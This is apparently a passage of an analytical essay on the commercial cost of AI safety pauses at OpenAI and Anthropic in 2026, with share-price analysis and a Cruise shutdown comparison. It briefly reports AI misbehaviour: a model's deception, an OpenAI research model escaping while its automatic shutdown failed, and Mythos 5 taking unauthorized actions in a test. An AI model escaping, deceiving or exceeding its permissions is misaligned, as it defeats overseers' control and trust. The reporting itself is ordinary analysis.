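OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it did not have to repeat pretraining. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer for an upgrade than planned.

By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall behind Fable 5.2 on 17 November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, which merges many tests into one scale, found the two models roughly level. Fable 5.2 had scored 174 points on that scale, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. On this measure OpenAI kept its lead for six weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, fell behind, and caught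 up about a week later.

The gap between the two models was wider on practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave both models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Some of that gap might come from the time OpenAI spent on safeguards, but Anthropic had also paused some training, and it may have just built a better model.

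Any loss of technical lead therefore looks small, though these results can't rule out a larger one. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as large an improvement as people expected, an October launch could have put OpenAI well ahead for a few weeks. Nobody outside the company knows how it would have scored. The rankings also measure only ability, so they don't show whether seven weeks was long enough to fix the deception.

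### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI would have had to pay this even if it had not paused any training. The higher figure is about 0.1% of its $12.3 billion operating loss in the second quarter.

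OpenAI's new monitoring may eventually take more computing time than its pause did. The company runs detectors and automated investigators alongside its models during training and testing, and estimates that they add roughly 20% to the computing power used to run those models. Over a year, that would equal about ten weeks of the monitored work, compared with two weeks for the pause. The comparison is rough, because training also uses computing power in other ways and OpenAI could put idle machines to other uses during a pause. Anthropic also diverted staff, moving about 150 product engineers to security work from April, though that began before the summer's incidents.

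Sales show little sign of damage from the summer pauses. OpenAI's revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter, and the share of Ramp's business clients that paid Anthropic edged up in August. But these figures are a poor test, because a training pause would reduce sales only later, by delaying new models. In August, Altman said that he still expected new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

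OpenAI delayed its plan to sell shares to the public. In mid-September Altman said that the company would not list in 2026, partly because of concerns about AI safety. It also had other reasons to wait. Its revenue rose by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was so far behind Anthropic. Anthropic had also paused training and still went public in November, so a pause was evidently not enough by itself to prevent a listing.

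The listing announcement also makes SoftBank's fall harder to interpret. On Saturday 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow development of its most advanced models, and Altman and Musk agreed. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13.2% on Monday, according to 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026). Associated Press' *Asian are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026) reported falls of more than 10% for SoftBank and 5.3% for the memory-chip maker SK Hynix.

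赵 (2026) reported in *AI开发放缓叠加油价飙升，日韩芯片股首当其冲，SK海力士跌超5%、软银暴跌11%* that SoftBank was down 11% during the morning, while the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, was down 2%. A jump in oil prices and the growing likelihood of a rise in US interest rates affected the whole market that day, so they can't explain a gap of nine points. But investors learned over the same weekend both that the leading labs wanted to slow down and that OpenAI would not list that year. The delayed listing alone could have hurt SoftBank, which would have to wait longer to sell its OpenAI shares on the open market.

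Kerry Craig, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, thought the calls to slow down would remain a matter of sentiment until they led to lower spending plans or delayed models. OpenAI delayed a model two weeks later, but the share prices of its other large partners are a poor measure of what that cost. To use invented numbers, if a company worth $3 trillion owned a quarter of an AI lab worth $1 trillion, and a cancelled release cut the lab's value by 5%, the company would lose $12.5 billion. That is about 0.4% of its own value, well within a normal day's movement. Microsoft's shares present roughly this problem. Nvidia and Oracle sell chips and computing power, so their sales depend on how much OpenAI spends. Skipping one release would not necessarily reduce that spending, and heavier monitoring would increase it.

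### Competing on caution without losing customers

Nolan thought OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. There is good evidence for the first part of that description. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training as well. OpenAI then stopped again and cancelled a model. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

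Anthropic was less cautious, however, about releasing Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September, within days of disclosing its pause. It had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had caught the previous version, Mythos 5, taking unauthorized actions during a test, so a company competing only on caution would have wanted the same testers to examine the new one.

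The timing of the announcements fits the concern about customers. OpenAI revealed its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic revealed its own after most of the work had resumed. By then customers no longer had any reason to worry about falling behind, and each company could still take credit for stopping. Gizmodo complained in *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* that the companies could appear as champions of safety without taking much initiative. Some Chinese internet users quoted by 刘 went further and wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a failed run.

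OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss as publicity, because the company announced it on the eve of its conference, two weeks after investors had reacted badly to talk of slowing down. But OpenAI still had a month-old flagship to sell and a base model it could reuse. The companies seem to have been willing to give up time and some computing power for safety, and to have avoided any step that would take a working product away from customers. Their actions that summer and autumn don't show whether they would accept a larger loss.

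Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also said the companies should use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

An incident at OpenAI later that month supports his view of the controls. In August the company had announced that staff would pause any suspicious activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. When its research model escaped on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

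## Anthropic's training delay and its share price, November 2026

On 30 November 2026, 11 days after its shares started trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day. Anthropic sells little besides AI, so a pause should affect its share price more visibly than it would affect that of Alphabet, which relies on advertising revenue. But Anthropic's shares had also risen 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, and investors were expecting news of a discovery in cryptography. The delay clearly caused no panic among shareholders, though it is much harder to tell whether they liked it.

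### What Anthropic had told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

By the first day of trading, the prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model to improve its protection against theft of the model's parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its directors' wider duties could reduce the value of the shares. The reason and length match the delay that Dario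 Amodei announced 11 days later, so this was probably the same one, and anyone who had read the prospectus carefully already knew part of the news.

In a published close reading of the October filing, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He thought the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but wanted every other measure to apply to the whole industry. The delay shows that he overstated this or that Anthropic changed its mind within weeks. He was more accurate about larger measures. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

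Mowshowitz also thought that the filing played down the danger of AI, while Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. The filing said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The two were probably judging it by different standards. The warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus, but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

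Mowshowitz's most important claim for judging a pause is that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The passages Nolan quotes support the first half, since Anthropic states in them that its models write "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". If the second half is also right, a long halt to that research would threaten the whole business, but a six-week delay is far too short to test this.

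### The listing and the founders' votes

Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. It sold the shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) noted that the debut had failed to revive investors' enthusiasm for AI companies. The shares fell on each of the next three trading days and at one point reached $73.85.

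Buyers of these shares have little say in whether Anthropic pauses. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and says that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The filing's cover pages only partly support this, because the founders don't control the choice of most directors. The pages also describe a special class of employee shares with votes on "certain limited matters", which is consistent with his claim about overruling the Trust but doesn't confirm it.

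Shareholders who disliked a pause could therefore sell, but they could not outvote the founders. A falling share price would still hurt Anthropic, because it would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of its employees' shares. The managers of an ordinary listed company would also have to worry about losing their jobs, so Anthropic's willingness to delay is weak evidence of what they would risk.

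### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

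The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models, to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved in recent months. Anthropic will wait 14 days before letting its researchers use a newly trained, more advanced model to develop better ones. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said it might become longer.

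Some press reports confused the delay with a withheld release. Nolan's headline announced a pause in the release of Anthropic's next model, although the company had not yet begun to train it. The confusion is understandable because Amodei's essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. Constantin describes that pause as ongoing, while Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes it in the past tense.

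Holding back a finished model loses revenue immediately, and Constantin reports that some launches were delayed. The pretraining delay can reduce sales only later. Rojas confirmed that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and the rest of the existing range stayed on sale.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their models are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The nonprofit METR had also just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

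The delay set Anthropic back by less than six full weeks because the company continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei wrote in a footnote would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The transfer of staff could set the company back more than the delay itself, since more than 100 people will stop working on better models and may not return to that work in January.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have been required to wait. Weeks earlier, it had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If this is the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have to delay when there was clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Amodei described a race in which companies are a few months apart, which suggests he didn't think Anthropic had that kind of lead.

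### How far the shares moved

Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88 on Friday 27 November. On Monday they rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reported, and closed at $106.45, up $14.57. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives a closing price of $102.32, but it appeared about two and a half hours before trading ended. More than half of the day's gain came after the opening jump, although Amodei's essay was already public by then.

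The wider market contributed little to the rise in Anthropic's shares. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% and the S&P 500 rose 0.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Subtracting the Nasdaq's return from Anthropic's 15.86% leaves a gain of 14.4 percentage points.

The terms of the offering valued Anthropic at up to $1.4 trillion, with a top price of $78 a share in the original range, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). That implies roughly 18 billion shares and a market capitalisation of about $1.65 trillion before the announcement. Monday's gain was therefore worth around $260 billion, or $240 billion after subtracting the market's rise, which is about three times what Alphabet lost on its worst day after the Gemini pause.

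Anthropic kept most of this gain over the following days. The shares were up about 3% during Tuesday's trading and rose 8% to $121.04 on Thursday 3 December, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported that they reached a record $124.17 on Friday, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the opening. That was still 7.5% above Monday's close.

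Other news makes these later prices hard to interpret. Late on Thursday, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds that track the index must therefore buy Anthropic's shares. On Friday, investors sold shares in AI companies generally, partly because OpenAI's revenue was disappointing.

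### Why an event study fails here

An event study needs a record of how the share price usually moves, such as the 120 days in MacKinlay's example. Monday was Anthropic's seventh day of trading, and the six days before it provide only five daily returns, because the first day has no previous close.

Those five returns don't show how Anthropic's share price moves with the market. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell on 23 November, although the Nasdaq-100 rose by 5.8% as investors welcomed the return of Nvidia's chief executive. *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that four days later Anthropic rose by 11% and the Nasdaq Composite by 2.3%. Beta would be negative based on the first day and nearly 5 based on the second. With a beta of 5, the market alone would account for about seven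 percentage points of Monday's rise.

The shortcut of setting beta to one gives the 14.4% above, but the result still has to stand out from the share's daily scatter. With only five earlier returns, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 standard deviations to about 3, because both the average and the scatter are so uncertain. The calculation is:

largest standard deviation at which Monday's rise is significant: 14.4 ÷ 3.04 = 4.7 points

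smallest standard deviation that the earlier days allow: 5.1 points

The second figure is based on only two days. Anthropic trailed the market by at least 5.8 points on 23 November and beat it by 8.7 points on 27 November. Even if the other three returns had fallen halfway between those two, the standard deviation would be 5.1 points. The margin is narrow, and the calculation uses the Nasdaq-100 for one day and the Nasdaq Composite for the rest. But the true standard deviation was probably larger, since the other three returns are unlikely to have all been at the midpoint. Chance could therefore explain a rise in Anthropic's shares that would be astonishing for Alphabet.

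The same scatter could hide a considerable cost. Suppose the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and investors discounted those profits at 10% a year. The company would lose about 1.1% of its value, or $18 billion. That estimate is too high in one respect, because Anthropic's current products stayed on sale, but it is too low if rivals use the time to win customers. An $18 billion loss would not be detectable in the share price, which ordinarily moved enough in a day to change the company's value by more than $80 billion.

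### What investors may have been reacting to

Investors may have welcomed a lower risk of disaster, but that doesn't easily explain the size of the rise. The prospectus had warned them about catastrophes that no insurer could cover, and Amodei was now spending time and staff on preventing one. But if a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, a gain of 14.4% means that investors raised their estimate of Anthropic's chance of avoiding one from, say, 80% to about 92%. Six weeks of extra security work at one company can't plausibly have raised it that much.

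Investors had better reason to think that the delay would cost Anthropic little. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless Anthropic extended the delay, and wrote that investors already expected short delays from a company with its record. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), which quotes him, also reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise money and had lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A delay costs a company less when its main rival is in difficulty. These facts explain why the shares didn't fall, but not why they gained $240 billion.

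The cryptography news is a more natural reason to buy. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. MarketWatch said Monday's close came ahead of an expected cybersecurity announcement, so investors may have been betting on it before they knew the details. The papers Anthropic published that day described an algorithm for quantum computers that in theory speeds up an attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards but poses no practical threat to them, according to 金融界's *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026).

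If the rumours had caused most of the rise, the share price should have fallen somewhat on Tuesday, once investors could read what Anthropic had actually found, but it rose. This is evidence against the cryptography explanation but doesn't disprove it, because even the milder result showed investors how good Anthropic's AI had become at mathematics.

The rise is also consistent with a share price that had not settled. The price had fallen below the offer price the week before and was already recovering when Amodei published his essay. Anthropic had sold nearly a billion shares, about 5% of the company, at $83 each, for a total of $81 billion. Many of the other owners could not sell for 180 days. With so few shares available, a moderate number of eager buyers can move the price a long way. Analysts were only beginning to publish their opinions. That Monday, the analyst Dan Ives forecast that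 the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year, and the investment firm Baird began recommending them the same week.

This last explanation is probably the main one, because it is the only one that also accounts for the rises of 8% on Thursday and 11% on Friday, neither of which followed news of a delay. The announcement may also have contributed, particularly if investors liked the proposals for regulation that Amodei made in the same essay. A law that slowed every company would help protect the leader's position, and Anthropic had the highest-ranked model at the time. Because the proposals and the delay were announced together, their effects on the share price can't be separated.

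Analysts' average price target had reached $131 by 2 December, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026). Analysts at investment banks tend to be generous to newly listed companies, so the target is weak evidence about the delay's effect. But none of the analysts MarketWatch counted recommended selling, and at least one surely would have if they had thought the delay seriously damaging.

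### How rivals and critics responded

No rival announced a matching delay. On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing that AI companies agree on a common standard for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The standard would limit how far such systems could exceed human abilities, and companies would adjust the limit as safety methods became more trustworthy. Altman admitted that this was only a broad idea and that the details would matter a lot. OpenAI lost nothing at the time by making the proposal, whereas Anthropic's delay did bring losses.

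Google DeepMind seemed to be speeding up while Anthropic slowed down. Constantin noted that a day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had publicly credited a leap in Gemini's abilities to AI improving itself. Amodei wants the law to restrain this process.

OpenAI's experience that autumn suggests that releasing a new model quickly does not guarantee more customers. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, after a muted response to GPT-6.2. The model's quality seems to have mattered as well as its timing. If Anthropic uses the extra weeks to build a better model, it may lose less than Amodei's description of the race implies.

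Critics from the AI safety movement thought the measures were too small. The head of research at CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that neither 14 days nor 60 to 90 days would contain the risk, and that Amodei's proposals could still bring the industry dangerously close to AI that fully improves itself. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, calling for a ban on research into such AI. Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

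The 14-day wait is particularly open to this criticism. Pretraining a frontier model can take months, and Anthropic can spend the two weeks on testing it would have to do anyway. It can also keep using the previous model for research. The longer wait that Amodei recommends for legislation would cost more, and he has not explained why Anthropic should adopt it only once the law requires it. He would probably answer, as the company did in February, that a careful developer acting alone falls behind careless ones.

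Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity, but that can't have been its only motive. The announcement answered critics in the same month as the listing, and it gave Amodei a sacrifice to point to when he asked Congress to restrain everyone else. But the company had apparently begun the delay, and mentioned it in the prospectus, before it had a share price to protect. It also moved senior staff away from building models, which is a lot to give up for a better reputation.

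The share price's response to an extension in January would be more informative. Investors would by then have a longer record of the share's ordinary movements, and Arounian's expectation that revenue would not suffer might no longer hold. Rivals would also have had time to show whether they meant to take advantage of the delay.

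## What short pauses suggest about a full unilateral shutdown

Customers could keep using Fable 5.2 even if Anthropic extended its training delay beyond January. In a unilateral shutdown, they would lose every Claude model while ChatGPT and Gemini stayed online. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the nearest precedent for a complete stop, though in another industry. It took its driverless fleet off the road in October 2023 and never reopened the service. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could afford a 90-day shutdown, but if many customers then stayed away, it might be unable to pay for the computing power it has already ordered.

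### What would be different

| | Recorded AI pauses | Shutdown of all of one company's models |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model, feature or training run | Every model, for every customer |
| Duration | Mostly days to months, with a return or replacement expected | Possibly no end date |
| Fallback | Usually another model from the same company | Only competitors' models |
| Contracts | The company could still supply most of what it had sold | The company could supply nothing |
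| Computing bills | Continuing sales helped to pay them | Due with no sales to pay them |
| Rivals | Free to advance, but customers still had a working product | Free to advance, and customers would need a new supplier |

A long shutdown does more harm when customers have no fallback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm loses $10,000 a day without Claude and that moving to another supplier would cost it $150,000. It will wait if it expects Claude back within 15 days. If it can use an older Claude model that cuts the daily loss to $2,000, it will wait up to 75 days. During the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, this firm would have stayed with Anthropic because Opus 4.8 was still online. If every model had been switched off, it would have left, and it would have done so on the first day if it had expected a long shutdown. Anthropic's losses therefore wouldn't rise in proportion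 to the length of a shutdown.

Anthropic's contracts would do little to keep customers during a shutdown. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic also had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, or about two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It could not earn that money while its models were off, and it might owe refunds to subscribers who had paid in advance.

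The customers also rely on Claude much more than they used to. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much by September. A firm that could have managed without Claude for a month in 2025 may now find that much harder, which gives it more reason to move quickly.

### Lost sales

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million works out at about $184 million a day. If it sold nothing during a shutdown, it would lose:

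19 days × $184 million = $3.5 billion

90 days × $184 million = $16.6 billion

The first figure is roughly 12 to 18 times the $200 million to $280 million in sales that Anthropic probably lost during the June suspension, which lasted just as long but left the older models running. Both figures assume that sales would otherwise have stayed at the third-quarter rate. The loss would be larger if sales would have grown, and smaller if some customers only postponed their work.

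They also assume every customer comes back. The next table adds one year of lost sales from customers who don't, again at the third-quarter rate of about $67 billion a year.

| Share of revenue lost for good | Lost in the first year after the return | Total for a 19-day shutdown | Total for a 90-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 10% | $6.7 billion | $10.2 billion | $23.3 billion |
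| 25% | $16.8 billion | $20.3 billion | $33.4 billion |
| 50% | $33.6 billion | $37.1 billion | $50.2 billion |

After a 90-day shutdown, losing a quarter of its business would cost Anthropic as much over the following year as the shutdown itself had. After a 19-day shutdown, losing about 5% would do the same. The recorded pauses are little help in estimating how much business Anthropic would lose, because in nearly all of them customers still had something to use. The largest customers may matter most. About 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, for a total of at least $2.5 billion. Switching would be expensive for these firms, but they are also the most able to keep a second supplier ready.

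### Cash and computing bills

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count. Nolan puts the figure at $146.6 billion for the end of September, but that includes a credit line that a bank might be slow to extend to a company with no sales. Anthropic's third-quarter costs were about $14.5 billion, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations. It could survive a 90-day shutdown even if it kept paying all of those costs, which would use about $14.2 billion, or 11% of the $131 billion.

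A longer shutdown would run into the computing contracts. Mowshowitz put these commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. The November filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That total makes the danger look more immediate than it is, since about half of it falls after 2030. The near-term payments matter more here:

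12 months from 1 October 2026: $70.7 billion

following 39 months, to the end of 2030: $451.6 billion − $70.7 billion = $380.9 billion, or about $9.8 billion a month

With no revenue from the start of October, $131 billion would cover these payments for about 18 months. The $81 billion from the listing would extend that to about 26 months if all of it went to the company. The 26-month figure is an upper limit, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. The calculation also spreads the later payments evenly and ignores salaries, so the money would probably run out sooner.

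Anthropic could avoid paying some of the bills. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that about $213.8 billion of the commitments were in deals that the company could terminate or that still depended on unmet conditions. But some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the machines idle. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure deals listed in the first filing.

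A lab that shut down might also sublet its computing capacity. Capacity was scarce enough in the third quarter that Anthropic paid far more for it short-term than under its long contracts, so subletting might be profitable, if the contracts permit it. However, the most likely tenants are other AI companies. If the lab had shut down because it thought frontier AI was dangerous, it would have to choose between paying for idle machines and helping its rivals train their models.

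The greater danger comes after the models return. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, which Kahn quotes, that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for these commitments. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimated that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. From October 2027, the computing payments alone average about $117 billion a year. To match that, Anthropic would need to multiply its present revenue by about 1.7. If it had lost half its business in a shutdown, it would need to multiply the remaining revenue by 3.5.

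Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. That leaves some room for a bad year, but a quarter without sales would be much worse than slow growth. Investors could cover the shortfall, but they would be lending to a company that had just shown it was willing to give up its income.

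### The technical lead

Epoch AI's index of model abilities gives a rough way to price lost research time. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If Anthropic's models stood still and its rivals kept up that average pace, it would lose:

6 weeks: 14 × 6 ÷ 52 = 1.6 points

90 days: 14 × 90 ÷ 365 = 3.5 points

one year: 14 points

A loss of 1.6 points might be hard to notice, since Fable 5.2 alone raised the record by five. But progress comes in jumps, and it may be speeding up. If it is now twice as fast as the average, as METR's estimate for Anthropic would suggest, each of these losses doubles. GPT-6.2 Astra is also about level with Fable 5.2 on this index, so the next good release from OpenAI or Google would put Anthropic behind.

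Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If the 93-day gap holds, then by about the end of a 90-day shutdown anyone could download a model as good as the one Anthropic had switched off. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a longer average lag of about four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, so points can be converted into time only roughly.

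Many customers could switch to open-weight models immediately. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could already do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given task length about four months after closed ones, so customers with very long tasks would have fewer choices and would probably go to OpenAI or Google. Downloaded models would also appeal to other customers who had just lost Claude, because the developer can't switch them off.

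How far Anthropic fell behind would depend on whether its own staff kept using the models. In June 2026 the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. If the shutdown covered internal use, Anthropic would lose its main programming tool as well as its sales, and safety researchers could no longer study Claude. If it covered only customers, research could continue and the technical loss might be small, but the shutdown would not address the danger Anthropic has lately stressed most, that of AI speeding up AI research.

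### Cruise

Cruise shows what can happen to a company that stops its whole service while a rival keeps operating. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

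Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise put some cars back on the road with human safety drivers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's main rival, Alphabet's Waymo, had grown from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October.

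The accident alone doesn't explain this outcome. Another driver had caused the first collision, and within weeks Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had caused the dragging.

Cruise's conduct did much more damage. The California regulator accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars and said it had not at first disclosed the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A company that had told regulators everything on the first day might have been back in service within months, so Cruise's conduct accounts for much of the length of the stop, and therefore much of its cost.

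The stop itself still hurt Cruise, which went on paying engineers while it earned no fares and collected no driverless miles, and Waymo used the time to expand. When General Motors gave up, it cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to build the business. The stop partly explains the competition but not the expense, since Cruise had lost billions of dollars before the accident. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable accident or suspension. General Motors might have reached the same decision a year or two later with its cars still running.

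Unlike Cruise, Anthropic has large sales, had an operating profit as recently as the second quarter, and has no parent company that can decide to close it. But it has also promised far more money to suppliers, and its customers can replace it more easily. An AI customer can switch to one of several strong models the same day, while someone who wanted a driverless ride in San Francisco in late 2023 could turn only to Waymo, which was still limiting who could ride.

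### Would it be ruinous?

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Its June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, called for the world to have a way of slowing AI development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the report repeated the objection to pausing alone.

The estimates above show how Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier in a long shutdown, because it would have too few customers to fund its computing power. Google's late start with chatbots supports the commercial side of this argument, and Anthropic, unlike Google, has no search advertising to fund a recovery. The argument is weaker for a short shutdown. Anthropic has enough cash for 90 days, and most users stayed with ChatGPT after OpenAI removed a model they loved, although they could switch to other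 OpenAI models.

Rivals have not waited for companies that slowed down. Anthropic overtook OpenAI after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and no competitor matched Anthropic's delay.

It is less certain that the lead would pass to someone less careful. Cruise lost its market to Waymo, which had a better safety reputation. Customers choose a replacement for its quality and price, so the business might go to a careful company or a careless one. In AI, the most likely winners would be OpenAI and Google, which both have safety frameworks, though the makers of cheap open-weight models would also gain. The loss to the world could be small or serious, depending on how much better Anthropic's safety practices are than those of the companies that replaced it, and Anthropic is a poor judge of that.

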